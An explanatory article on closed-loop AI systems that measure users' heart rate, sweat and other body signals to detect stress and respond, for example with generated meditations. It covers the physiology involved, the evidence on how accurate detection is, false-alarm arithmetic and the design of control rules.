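# AI systems that sense and change users' emotional arousal

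## What a physiological feedback loop is

A physiological feedback loop is a system that measures a person's body, estimates the person's state from the measurements, acts to change that state, and then measures again to choose its next action. *EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) describes an earphone for office workers that does this. A light sensor in the ear tracks the wearer's pulse. When the pulse stays above the wearer's usual level and its beat-to-beat variation drops, a language model writes a guided meditation, and a synthetic voice reads it into the wearer's ear. The meditation stops once the pulse is back to normal.

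The wearer can choose the voice and theme beforehand but never has to ask for the meditation, whereas someone has to open an ordinary meditation app.

### Arousal, valence and the nerves behind them

Most of these systems aim at arousal, meaning how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated. Arousal is distinct from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. The pairing comes from the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, which treats moods and emotions as points on a plane. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper about misreadings of a later version of the model, describes Russell's axes as running from pleasure to displeasure and from alert to sleepy. The axes divide the plane into four regions. *Affect and Mindfulness as Predictors of Change in Mood Disturbance, Stress Symptoms*, a study of yoga for cancer survivors, gives an example of each: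 energy is pleasant with high arousal, tension is unpleasant with high arousal, calmness is pleasant with low arousal, and tiredness is unpleasant with low arousal.

A pulse sensor helps answer the first of Russell's questions (how activated?) far more than the second (how pleasant?). Someone thrilled by good news and someone dreading a meeting can both have a racing heart, and an earphone that senses only the pulse might well play them the same meditation. Lowering arousal also does not always make a person feel better, since going from energetic to tired lowers it too.

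Body signals track arousal because of the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that control the heart, glands and gut without deliberate effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and causing sweating. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart, chiefly through the vagus nerve, and has the stronger effect at rest. According to *A healthy heart is not a metronome*, a review of the heart's anatomy and rhythm, the heart's own pacemaker would fire about 107 times a minute in a 20-year-old and 90 times in a 50-year-old without nerve input, yet the average resting pulse is 75. A young adult's pulse can therefore rise by roughly 30 beats a minute when the vagus nerve becomes less active, without any sympathetic stimulation.

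Parasympathetic nerves affect the heart in under a second, while sympathetic nerves take more than five seconds. Only the parasympathetic nerves are fast enough to do much to change the gap between one heartbeat and the next, so engineers read short-term heart rate variability (HRV) as a sign of vagal (parasympathetic) activity. This is also why a drop in short-term HRV often accompanies stress. According to *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance*, sympathetic nerves also make the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which the blood carries to the heart.

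Only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system controls the sweat glands, while the heart is also slowed by the parasympathetic branch. Skin conductance and heart rate can therefore respond differently to arousal. In the experiment reported in *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, more arousing material raised participants' skin conductance, as expected, but their heart rate fell and their heart rate variability (HRV) rose. A device that relied on the pulse alone would have scored them as calmer.

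### The loop in four steps

In *Fundamentals of physiological computing*, a review that much of the later work builds on, Fairclough (2008) calls the circuit between body and machine a "biocybernetic loop." The loop has four steps, and each passes something different to the next.

1. Measure. A sensor records a raw signal; the one in EarStreAM takes 200 light readings a second. Software removes the noise that movement causes and passes on a few numbers, such as heart rate and HRV.
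2. Infer. The system turns those numbers into an estimate of the person's state. The estimate can be a yes or no ("stressed"), a label ("angry") or a score. In one study Fairclough and colleagues scored mental effort as *a* × breathing rate − *b* × blink rate + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants.
3. Decide. A control rule compares the estimate with a threshold or a target state and issues a command. In the mental effort study the rule had the form: if effort exceeds *y*, adapt the system.
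4. Act. The device carries out the command by playing a sound, vibrating or changing a game's difficulty. What goes on to the next step is now a stimulus that the person may or may not notice, and any effect it has shows up in the next measurement.

Jacucci, Fairclough and Solovey (2015), in *Physiological Computing*, divide the loop differently, into three stages (collection, analysis and translation), and include both the decision and the action in translation. Separating the decision from the action makes faults easier to locate, because a system can correctly detect that someone is stressed but choose a useless remedy, or choose a good one and deliver it too late.

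The loop closes when the system returns from the fourth step to the first, and the system can use this return to correct itself. Fairclough, in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, gives the example of software that offers help to a frustrated user. If the next readings show no drop in frustration, the software tries calming music and checks a third time. Over many sessions, it can record which responses worked for this user and favour those, which Fairclough calls second-order adaptation.

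People already manage their own state, for instance by drinking coffee when tired or trying harder when a task gets difficult, so Stephens, Dehais and colleagues describe the machine's circuit as a "loop upon a loop" in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*. This complicates the evidence on every system of this kind. A racing heart usually slows on its own. If it slows during a meditation, the loop's readings alone can't show whether the meditation slowed it or it would have slowed anyway. Finding out requires a comparison with people who received no meditation, or a sham one.

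### Negative and positive feedback

Negative feedback shrinks the gap between a state and its target. Suppose someone's heart rate is 10 beats a minute above the target and each pass through the loop removes half of the remaining gap. The gap goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If *d* is the gap and *k* is the strength of the correction, each pass turns *d* into (1 − *k*)*d*. Positive feedback widens the gap, turning *d* into (1 + *k*)*d*, so with the same *k* of one half it grows from 10 to 15 to 22.5, until the body or the designer sets a limit. ("Positive" refers to the direction of the push, not to pleasantness.) In negative feedback, the correction overshoots the target if *k* is greater than 1, and the swings get larger each time if *k* is greater than 2. Real bodies respond with delays and never this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why a calming system should not correct too strongly.

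NASA researchers tried both kinds of feedback on people in the 1990s. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted to know how much of a flight deck's work to automate, given that a pilot with nothing to do except watch tends to drift. They recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and computed an index of engagement. The best of their four candidates was

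beta power / (alpha power + theta power),

where beta waves are the fast ones associated with alertness and alpha and theta are slower ones that tend to strengthen as attention slackens.

Freeman (1995) repeated the experiment for NASA in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*. Participants used a joystick to do a tracking task that the computer could take over. Under negative feedback, the computer took over when the index rose, leaving the person less to do, and returned the task when the index fell. Positive feedback reversed this rule, so people who were becoming more engaged kept the joystick, while people who were becoming less engaged lost it and could disengage further.

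Pope and colleagues used this set-up to test the index itself. If the index really measured engagement, negative feedback should hold it in a narrow band, with frequent switches between manual and automatic control, while positive feedback should produce long, irregular stretches of one or the other. Their study had only six participants. Freeman tested 36, divided among three indices, and found the predicted pattern only for the beta/(alpha + theta) index. With the other two, switches were if anything more frequent under positive feedback. The average tracking error was about 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07 against 12.03). This comparison covers 18 people, because Freeman lost the performance data for the rest to technical problems.

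The choice between negative and positive feedback depends on the system's purpose. Fairclough recommends negative feedback where safety matters, because it keeps an operator within a stable zone. He sees a case for positive feedback in games and learning, where a system might keep raising its demands as the user becomes more absorbed. A designer could also alternate the two, challenging the user for a while and then allowing time to consolidate. Systems meant to calm people use negative feedback, though often in only one direction. EarStreAM, for example, acts when its wearer seems too aroused but not when the wearer is falling asleep.

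### Monitoring, biofeedback and adaptation

Many devices measure the body without closing a loop in this way. Fairclough and Gilleade (2014), in *Meaningful Interaction with Physiological Computing*, sort the field into input control, ambulatory monitoring and biocybernetic adaptation. Input control has little to do with regulating arousal because the user gives deliberate commands, such as moving a cursor with their eyes or brain signals.

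Ambulatory monitoring means recording body signals as people go about their day and showing the data to someone, such as a doctor following an outpatient's blood pressure, a worried relative, or the wearer. The device does not act on the data, so any change in the wearer's state depends on what people do with it.

Biofeedback shows people their own physiological signals in real time so that they can learn to change them. The machine measures and displays the signals, while the person decides and acts. Fairclough and Gilleade treat biofeedback as the "parent" of all the other categories. In 2007, professional bodies agreed on a definition, quoted in the review *Biofeedback in Pediatric, Adolescent, and Young Adult Cancer Care*, in which the purpose of biofeedback is learning and the changes can last after the person stops using the instrument.

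In biocybernetic adaptation, the machine decides how to respond to the user's physiological signals. Fairclough cites a version of the video game *Pong* that became easier when the player's body showed signs of anxiety and harder when the anxiety fell. The player did not need to learn anything, or even to know that the difficulty depended on their body. Losing the skill that biofeedback tries to teach is a drawback, but adaptive systems are attractive because they can help someone who is too busy or too upset to practise.

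Fairclough and Gilleade present their categories as a continuum, and some products fit more than one. A watch that charts its owner's pulse is a monitor. If the owner watches the live reading while breathing slowly, the watch is being used for biofeedback. If it starts a breathing exercise unprompted, it is adaptive.

### From alpha waves to language models

Biofeedback predates these AI systems. In the late 1950s, Joe Kamiya routinely tested electrodes on people who were still awake in a sleep laboratory at the University of Chicago. He saw their alpha waves come and go and wondered whether they could feel the difference. Schwartz, Collura and colleagues (2016), in *The History and Definitions of Biofeedback and Applied Psychophysiology*, a chapter that Kamiya co-wrote, describe a later series of studies in which a tone grew louder as a trainee's alpha waves strengthened, and the trainee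 tried to make it louder. Alpha activity fell below its starting level in the first two sessions and did not exceed it until the fourth. One trainee remarked, "The harder I try, the more the tone goes away." In an earlier two-stage design, people first learned to recognise their alpha state and then to enter it on a prompt; *Neurofeedback learning modifies the incidence rate of alpha spindles* gives Kamiya's reported success rate as 80%.

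Around the same time, Neal Miller and Leo DiCara reported that rats could learn to change their heart rate even when paralysed, which meant they could not be using their muscles to change it indirectly. The finding was startling because most scientists thought such functions could not be changed by this kind of learning. Other laboratories could not reproduce it, and neither could Miller's own, despite long and careful attempts. By then the finding had already encouraged researchers to try similar training on humans. The field got its name in October 1969, when the Biofeedback Research Society held its first meeting in Santa Monica (Moss, 1998, *The Birth of Biofeedback*). Manufacturers were soon selling home "alpha training units" on little evidence, and scientific scepticism grew through the 1970s.

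Cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave biofeedback the principle that nobody can control a variable without information about it. In Kamiya's laboratory the information went to the trainee, whereas the NASA loop of 1995 sent it to a computer, which did the controlling. Two years later Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* gave its name to a field concerned with emotion more broadly. Researchers in that field who used body signals provoked emotions in the laboratory, sometimes by sabotaging the computer mouse, and trained software to tell the resulting bodily changes apart. In a 2008 review, Fairclough described the work on pilots, emotions and games in terms of the same loop, but stressed that research was still at an early stage.

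Language models are a recent addition to these loops. In the related work that Hummel and colleagues cite, the earliest use of AI to personalise meditations dates from 2024, and the first system to link it to body sensors is StreAM, an early prototype from 2026 on which they built EarStreAM. A language model greatly widens the range of responses in the fourth step of the loop, because it can compose a new one each time, whereas *Pong* could only become easier or harder. The EarStreAM paper presents a conference demonstration in which visitors can trigger the system by plunging a hand into cold water and doing timed arithmetic. It reports no trial, so it doesn't show whether the responses calm anyone.

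## What body signals can and cannot show

EarStreAM's estimate of its wearer's stress could be wrong because the light sensor miscounts the pulse, for example after the earphone comes loose. It could also be wrong when the count is accurate, because a fast pulse doesn't always mean stress. Better hardware helps reduce miscounting, but it helps much less with identifying why the pulse is fast.

### Sweat

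Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance as the sweat glands become more or less active. A device measures it by applying a small voltage between two electrodes and recording how easily current flows. Sweat raises the reading because it is salty and conducts well. The reading drifts slowly over minutes and also has brief peaks, which typically begin one to three seconds after something startling or upsetting and take several more seconds to fade. Because only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, EDA is about the most direct sign of sympathetic arousal that a wearable can detect.

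Sweat also cools the body, so a warm room or a brisk walk can raise the reading in someone who is calm. Coffee can raise it too. Movement also causes errors by shifting the electrodes. *Characterization of sympathicotonia in post‐covid condition (long covid) and healthy controls*, which used a commercial EDA ring, lists moisture as another source of false signals.

People differ widely in how much they sweat, so a raw conductance value means little by itself. The ring in that study, from the Finnish company Nuanic, needs 12 hours of wear to establish the wearer's typical values, then gives a score from 1 to 100 every minute. If the wearer is under strain during those 12 hours, later strain might look ordinary. *Evaluating Wearable Electrodermal Activity as a Candidate Digital Biomarker of Occupational Well-Being* reports about 83% agreement between the ring and laboratory equipment, but cautions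 that this figure applies to the skin measurement and does not validate the score. A loop built on such a ring would probably act on the score.

### Pulse and heart rate variability

A photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels, the blood absorbs some of the light, and the reading dips. Software finds the dips and times the gaps between them.

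Heart rate is relatively easy to measure, especially at the finger. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a review of 107 studies, found that rings agree closely with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes. The review suggests that fingers give better readings than wrists because of their blood supply and because their movement disturbs the signal less. *An Adjustable Smart Ring to Monitor Pulse Rate* cites a meta-analysis in which rings' average error at night was only −0.4 beats a minute. Such an average can hide large errors, because a ring that read 10 beats too high half the time and 10 too low the other half would have an average error of zero. Sleepers also keep fairly still. During the day, walking can shake the sensor in a rhythm that software mistakes for a pulse, and cold can weaken the signal by reducing blood flow to the fingers.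 *Development of a Rotation-Robust PPG Sensor for a Smart Ring* reports that signal quality in a conventional sensor layout also varies substantially as the ring turns on the finger.

Heart rate variability (HRV) demands much more of the sensor. A common short-term measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences between beat intervals:

RMSSD = √(mean of the squared differences between each interval and the next)

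Suppose four successive intervals last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds (ms). The differences are 40, −30 and 40. Their squares are 1,600, 900 and 1,600, which average about 1,367, and the square root of that is about 37 ms.

Now suppose the sensor records one beat, the one between the 840 and 810 ms intervals, 20 ms too late. Those intervals become 860 and 790 ms, the differences become 60, −70 and 60, and RMSSD rises to about 64 ms. The four intervals still add up to 3.3 seconds, so the heart rate is still 73 beats a minute. But HRV has risen by about 70%, and because low HRV is supposed to be a sign of stress, the wearer now looks calmer. Small timing errors like this are harder to catch than a missed beat, which would have given an RMSSD of 825 ms, a value that software can easily recognise as impossible and discard.

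Devices usually compute RMSSD over a minute or so of beats, so it reacts more slowly than heart rate, which can change within a beat or two. Exercise and standing up lower it. Breathing also affects it, because the heart speeds up slightly on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath. Slow, deep breathing therefore tends to raise RMSSD even in someone who is as worried as before. If a loop prompts its user to breathe slowly and then checks RMSSD, it is partly measuring whether the user followed the instruction.

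### Breathing, pupils, brain waves and cameras

A stretchy belt around the chest can measure breathing directly, and software can estimate it from how the pulse speeds up and slows down. At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds, so a device needs perhaps half a minute of data for a steady estimate. Talking and laughing disrupt the rhythm of breathing, and exercise makes it faster. People can also change their breathing at will, which they can't easily do with sweating.

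Pupils start to widen within about half a second of an arousing sight or sound, but usually by well under a millimetre. Light has a much larger effect and can narrow a pupil from around 8 mm in the dark to 2 mm in bright sun. Mental effort also widens pupils. A laboratory can control for the effect of light by keeping the lighting constant. A video game is close to the worst case for eye tracking, because each bright explosion on the screen narrows the pupils just when the player may be getting more excited.

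EEG voltages are only tens of millionths of a volt. They respond to events within a fraction of a second, although measures such as the beta ratio in NASA's engagement index need at least a second or two of signal. Blinks and facial muscles produce larger voltages than the brain. Muscle activity also overlaps with the beta band, so someone clenching their jaw could look more "engaged" on that index without paying more attention.

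Cameras can measure the pulse without touching anyone. Facial skin changes colour with each heartbeat, too slightly for the eye to notice, and software recovers the rhythm by averaging over many pixels. Flickering light, head movements, make-up and video compression can all hide the signal, and it tends to be weaker in darker skin, which absorbs more of the light. The frame rate also limits how precisely software can time each beat. A camera that takes 30 frames a second has 33 ms between frames, almost as long as the RMSSD in the example above. Software can interpolate between frames, but an ordinary webcam still measures heart rate much better than HRV.

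### Why a racing heart is ambiguous

Physical effort makes it even harder to tell pleasant from unpleasant arousal. In *Why Two Emotions Can Produce the Exact Same Biometric Signal* (2026), the software engineer Shradha Puri describes waiting nervously to give a keynote speech and noticing that a smart ring showed much the same heart rate pattern and stress score as it did during Pilates classes. Climbing stairs can speed up the heart and make the palms sweat, just as fear or excitement can. A system needs other information to identify the cause of the signal.

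A motion sensor can partly separate exertion from stress. Garmin's watches, which appear in many of the studies below, use heart rate variability (HRV) to compute a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, the watch stops scoring when it detects physical activity, so that exertion is not counted as stress, though posture and time of day may still affect the result. Scoring can resume before the body has recovered. After someone climbs stairs, for example, the heart can take several minutes to settle, and the wearer may be sitting at a desk with a raised pulse and no movement to explain it.

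Other engineers add sensors. A patch from Northwestern University uses a motion sensor and a tiny microphone to pick up the heart and lungs, and also measures skin temperature, heat flow and skin conductance. John Rogers, who led its development, argues in Northwestern University's *wearable polygraph detects hidden stress* (2026) that even three or four measurements are too few to identify stress reliably. At the University of California, Irvine, engineers have combined heart rate and skin conductance with a patch that detects cortisol, a stress hormone, in sweat. They did so, according to a news item from the Association of American Universities, because confounders such as physical activity often cause false positives and false negatives in heart signals, skin conductance and skin temperature. Cortisol also has drawbacks for a closed loop, because it takes many minutes to rise after a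 stressful event and follows a strong daily rhythm.

Extra sensors should help a good deal in identifying exertion and heat, which leave other traces such as movement and warm skin. Fear and excitement are harder to tell apart, because a frightened person and an excited person may both be sitting still. More sensors can separate them only if the two emotions affect the body differently.

### Do emotions have bodily signatures?

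Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether different emotions produce different patterns of change in the body. *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010) reviewed 134 publications and found considerable specificity, meaning that different emotions tended to go with different combinations of changes in the heart, skin and breathing. This was particularly true when broad emotions were divided into subtypes. For example, sadness with crying looked different from sadness without it.

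Siegel and colleagues (2018) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?*, a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies. On average, emotions changed the body, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and the same emotion often produced different responses in different studies. In their view, "fear" covers a varied population of bodily states. For example, a person might freeze in front of a snake but run from a fire, and these actions require different heart activity.

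But averages across studies could miss a real pattern. Laboratories provoke emotions in different ways and often record only one or two signals, though an emotion's signature might lie in a combination of several. Kragel and LaBar (2013) had looked for combinations within a single experiment, in which volunteers watched films and listened to music that evoked fear, anger, sadness, surprise, contentment or amusement. Software identified the emotional state 58% of the time from heart, skin, breathing and stomach signals together, far better than guessing, and 88% of the time from the volunteers' own ratings. The body signals therefore carried some information about specific emotions, at least under controlled conditions, but asking the volunteers was cheaper and more accurate.

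Later evidence on pleasant emotions favours the sceptics. Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) pooled 120 articles on 11 positive emotions, including excitement, joy and awe, and found either no increase in bodily activity or increases that varied greatly between studies. Even for panic attacks, which are so intense, Gomes, Pato and colleagues (2023) describe mixed results in *A Survey on Wearable Sensors for Mental Health Monitoring*. Some ECG patterns matched the attacks and others seemed unrelated.

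A system needs to distinguish fear from anger if it labels its user "angry" and chooses its words accordingly, but not if it aims only to lower arousal. Such labels would rely on bodily differences between emotions that two large meta-analyses failed to find consistently.

### Stress detection in the laboratory

Stress looks like a more promising target because it is broader than any one emotion. In a typical experiment, volunteers rest and then do something unpleasant, and software learns to tell the two periods apart. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a systematic review, lists several small studies with accuracies above 90%.

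Chen and Lee (2023) had 30 students solve Sudoku puzzles for 15 minutes at a time in three settings: with noise, under observation, and in comfort. They recorded the students' pulse, ECG and EEG. Their models recognised the students' self-reported stress levels with 95% to 99% accuracy. Can and colleagues (2020) recorded 32 primary school teachers during a lecture, an exam and a recovery period. Models personalised to individual teachers reached up to 94% accuracy from heart signals and 100% from electrodermal activity (EDA).

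These results are less impressive than they look, because each participant gave only three stress ratings, one per session, and the many short stretches of signal from a session all share its rating. A model could therefore score well by recognising the session from noise, posture, room temperature or how long the sensor has been on the skin, rather than detecting stress. This risk is greatest when the training and test data both include stretches from the same session, because neighbouring stretches from one person resemble each other whatever that person is feeling. Personalised models also need stress ratings from each new user before they can work for that person.

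### Stress detection in daily life

Outside the laboratory, researchers can check a device by comparing its readings with people's own reports of how they feel. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, did this with 781 students in the Netherlands. The students wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered up to 352 short surveys each. The watch data agreed robustly with their reports of sleep and less well with their reports of tiredness. For most students, the watch's stress measure had very weak or no association with the stress they reported.

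The mismatch probably has causes beyond a faulty sensor. *Psychophysiological and Neurobiological Responses to Deception and Emotional Stimuli* cites earlier studies in which Garmin's score correlated moderately to strongly with standard HRV measures, particularly at rest. If so, the watch measures roughly what it is designed to measure, and the mismatch is mostly between HRV and what students mean by "stressed." Siepe and colleagues suggest both differences in meaning and measurement problems as explanations. A student might report stress about an essay due next week without much bodily arousal at that moment. The pause in scoring during activity could also matter, since someone running to catch a train gets no stress score.

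Other student research has produced similar results. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a scoping review, includes work by Van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score was associated with pleasant moods of moderate and high intensity but not with high-arousal unpleasant moods. This is a problem for a system meant to calm users, because tension and anger are the states it most needs to detect. The review also includes a study by Rosenbach and colleagues, in which heart rate alone tracked reported stress better than the stress score did. Converting a pulse into a stress score may therefore lose some useful information.

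Self-reports are imperfect too, and Siepe and colleagues caution against assuming that either measure is the truth. But in a system meant to relieve stress, a mismatch between the signals and the user's reports is a serious problem whichever is wrong, because the system will seem to the user to interrupt at the wrong times. The association was absent for most students but not necessarily for all, so a designer could collect reports from each new user for a few weeks and switch on automatic responses only for those whose signals match their reports.

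Such a trial period would matter less if a model worked on people it wasn't trained on. To check this, researchers train the model on some participants and test it on others. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* did this with 245 people with depression, training models on 195 and testing them on the other 50. The models used phone and smartwatch data and did better than chance on 11 of 15 questions about feelings, motivation and pleasure. This is good evidence that the signals carry some information that holds from one person to another. But "better than chance" is a low bar for a system that will act on each estimate. The most useful stretches of data also ran from 15 minutes to three hours, depending on the sensor, and a system that needed an hour of data to detect a bad mood would be too slow to respond to a sudden fright.

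### Sensor foundation models

One response to these weaknesses is to train on far more data. A sensor foundation model first learns general patterns from a huge collection of mostly unlabelled recordings, for example by filling in hidden parts of a recording. Developers then adapt it to a task with a much smaller labelled set. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that this approach should replace the current practice of training a separate small model for each sensor and task. Some versions also connect the sensor data to a language model, which can then answer questions about someone's sleep or fitness.

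There is some evidence that the approach scales. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Narayanswamy and colleagues in which performance improved steadily with more data and larger models, and the models needed relatively few labels for new tasks. However, demonstrations so far have mostly used the same hardware in the same place on the body. Readings vary with the device, its position and the wearer's build, and Cai and colleagues warn that larger scale might amplify these differences rather than reduce them. Sensors also drop out in ordinary use, so a model must handle missing signals.

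Labels for emotion are scarce. The datasets Cai and colleagues list include ECG recordings from 234,000 people, labeled for disease and mortality. The emotion datasets for which they give the number of participants have 44, 49 and 77. A doctor can add a diagnosis to a recording years later, but nobody can find out then how the person felt during it. Pretraining can reduce the number of labels a model needs, and it should help with noise and with differences between bodies. It will not separate fear from excitement when the two produce the same signals.

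### The 2026 smart ring

McRae's *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* (November 2026) reports on a ring that detects stress "with 92% accuracy." Md Farhad Hassan, Yasser Khan and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed the ring and published the work in *Science Advances*. Their main advance is measuring sweat gland activity with light, which avoids electrodes that slip or dry out in long use. *Detecting Human Stress with Light* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026) explains the method. The signal from one near-infrared LED, at 960 nanometres, changes with the water that sweat brings into the skin. A second LED, at 1,250 nanometres, serves as a reference, so that software can discount changes that affect both signals. The same hardware measures pulse and HRV. A neural network of under 28 kilobytes runs on the ring and produces a result in about 33 milliseconds,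 so the raw body data can stay on the device.

Вильтовский, in *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, a Russian news report, gives the accuracy in three tests alongside that of conventional gel electrodes:

| Test | Ring | Gel electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Stress or relaxation, six people | 92.3% | 77.95% |
| With exercise and heat sweating added | 100% | 74.58% |
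| After 12 hours of wear, two people | 79.55% | 57.35% |

So the headline figure comes from short tests on six people. The result after 12 hours, about 80% in two people, is more relevant to a loop that runs all day. Oddly, accuracy rose to 100% when the task became harder. The ring's motion sensor and thermometer may make exertion and heat easy to detect, but with so few people a perfect score could also be luck. The 86% figure in the coverage measures how closely the optical signal followed the electrode signal, not how often the ring was right about stress.

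The comparison with electrodes is more encouraging than any single number, because the ring did better in all three tests, and by a wider margin when conditions were closer to daily life. It is not yet known whether this holds for other people. The team plans a yearlong study with 40 people in offices, and still has to deal with heavy sweat, which disturbs the optical signal. The tests compared stress with relaxation, exertion and heat. Telling stress from pleasant excitement would be harder, for the reasons above.

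### How many alarms would be right

Even a detector that was 92% accurate in daily life would raise many false alarms, because most moments are not stressful. Suppose that 10% of moments are stressful, and that the detector raises an alarm in 92% of them (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 92% of calm ones (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative; the ring's reported 92.3% is its overall accuracy in a short test.

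Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are stressful and the detector catches 92 of them. The other 900 are calm, and it raises a false alarm in 8% of those, which is 72. That makes 164 alarms, of which 92, or about 56%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = *se* × *p* / (*se* × *p* + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − *p*)),

where *se* is the sensitivity, *sp* is the specificity and *p* is the share of moments that are stressful. If only 2% of moments are stressful, the share of correct alarms drops to 19%. Silence is much more trustworthy. In the original example, the detector is right in about 99% of the moments when it raises no alarm.

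A Garmin watch takes a reading every three minutes. At that rate, the same assumptions give about 29 correct alarms and 23 false ones over a 16-hour day. The wearer might notice fewer than 23 separate mistakes, because the causes of false alarms, such as a hot room or a third coffee, tend to last, so the false alarms would probably cluster. A device that only charts its readings would record each false alarm as a wrong point, but a closed-loop device can respond to it by starting a meditation or a vibration that the wearer didn't need.

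Specificity matters more than sensitivity here. If the detector caught every stressful moment but still raised false alarms in 8% of calm ones, only 58% of its alarms would be right. For 90% of its alarms to be right while it still caught 92% of stressful moments, it would need a specificity of about 98.9%, which means about one false alarm in every 88 calm moments instead of one in 12 or 13. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, since a device that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate under the same assumption that 10% of moments are stressful.

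## How the system decides when and how to act

Even a good detector raises many false alarms, so how well the system works depends heavily on its control rule, which determines when and how it acts. These rules range from a single cut-off to a language model, and even the simplest require several design choices.

### Threshold rules

A threshold rule carries out a fixed action only when a measurement crosses a set value. The EarStreAM earphone uses such a rule, which Hummel and colleagues describe in enough detail to follow step by step.

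The system first estimates a baseline for the wearer. It starts from published averages for people of the same age, gender and fitness. Over the first five minutes it gives more weight to the wearer's own readings, until they make up 70% of the baseline and the averages 30%. For example, if the average pulse is 77 beats a minute and the wearer's is 67, the baseline is 0.3 × 77 + 0.7 × 67 = 70. Suppose the same calculation gives a baseline RMSSD of 40 ms.

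By default, the system detects stress when heart rate is more than 10% above its baseline and HRV is more than 10% below its own. For this wearer, that means a heart rate above 77 and an RMSSD below 36 ms. A heart rate of 80 with an RMSSD of 38 ms doesn't count as stress, because the RMSSD isn't low enough. The system checks both measures every three seconds and starts a meditation only when the stress is sustained.

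A movement filter can stop the system from starting an intervention. It checks the previous five minutes and blocks the intervention if at least 40% of that time (two minutes) was light movement, 20% moderate, 5% vigorous or 2% (six seconds) intense. The system should therefore wait about five minutes after someone runs upstairs, by which time their heart rate has usually dropped considerably.

The language model writes the meditation in segments of about 280 words, each lasting a little over two minutes at a slow 120 words a minute. After each segment, the system checks only heart rate and stops if it is at or below the baseline of 70 beats per minute. Starting at 77 and stopping at 70 keeps the system from switching on and off whenever the pulse hovers around a single threshold. But a pulse naturally varies by several beats, so it will probably dip to 70 eventually whether or not the meditation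 helps.

HRV plays no part in the stop rule because it responds more slowly. Some of that slowness comes from the arithmetic, since the system computes RMSSD over as much as five minutes of heartbeats. Suppose stress cuts the wearer's RMSSD from 40 to 30 ms at once. RMSSD averages squares, so if *f* is the share of the five minutes that comes from the stressful period, the reading reaches 36 ms when

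900*f* + 1,600(1 − *f*) = 1,296,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.43, or about 2 minutes and 10 seconds. After a long spell of stress, the reading would need nearly three minutes of calm to climb back above 36 ms. Checking every three seconds does not make the system respond in three seconds.

EarStreAM is a demonstration, and its effect has not been tested in a trial. To respond quickly, it shortens the baseline to 30 seconds and lowers the threshold to 3%, so the same wearer would trigger it at about 72 beats a minute and 39 ms. A visitor might reach those values just by talking.

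In *StreAM*, Bennardo, Weber and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier prototype with ten university employees, who wore a chest belt for up to an hour while they used it. The employees rated it 5.8 out of 7 for reducing stress, but there was no control group, and people may well rate any short break at work highly. Timing got the lowest rating, 4.3, and was plainly off for three of the ten. Two got a meditation immediately, and the third got one only because the researchers had set the system to start by itself after an hour.

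### False triggers and drifting baselines

A system can reduce false triggers by waiting until the signal has been abnormal for a while. Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*, tested a phone app, RELAX, that acts on body signals only if two measures of heart rate variability both indicate stress in two consecutive five-minute windows. The measures are RMSSD and the LF/HF ratio, which compares slower with faster rhythms in the heartbeat and which the app treats as higher under stress.

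The system in Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger's *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (2025) waited longer before acting. It spent a day learning how each person's RMSSD falls with movement. On later days it flagged any minute in which RMSSD was at least half a standard deviation below the value expected for that amount of movement, and it sent a prompt when it had flagged 13 of the last 28 minutes. If the values follow a bell curve, about 31% of ordinary minutes will be that low, or roughly 9 in 28, so 13 is above the number expected by chance, but not by a huge margin.

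The 13-minute rule cannot respond to a sudden fright until at least 13 minutes later, when the person may have calmed down. A system can act sooner if it starts by asking the user a question. *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (2024) reports a study in which body signals triggered prompts to 122 people several times a day for 100 days. Each prompt asked whether they were stressed and, if so, the likely cause. After a false trigger, the user only has to tap the screen instead of dealing with an unwanted meditation.

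Baselines cause a different kind of error. EarStreAM sets its baseline in the first five minutes, but resting heart rate changes over the day. If the wearer's ordinary pulse rises from 70 to 76 after lunch, it is one beat below the start line and six above the stop line, so a meditation could start easily and go on for a long time. If instead the wearer had rushed to the office and the baseline had been set at 80, the start line would be 88 and the system might not start a meditation all day. Participants in the StreAM test also said that a baseline taken while sitting still might not represent calm, ordinary work.

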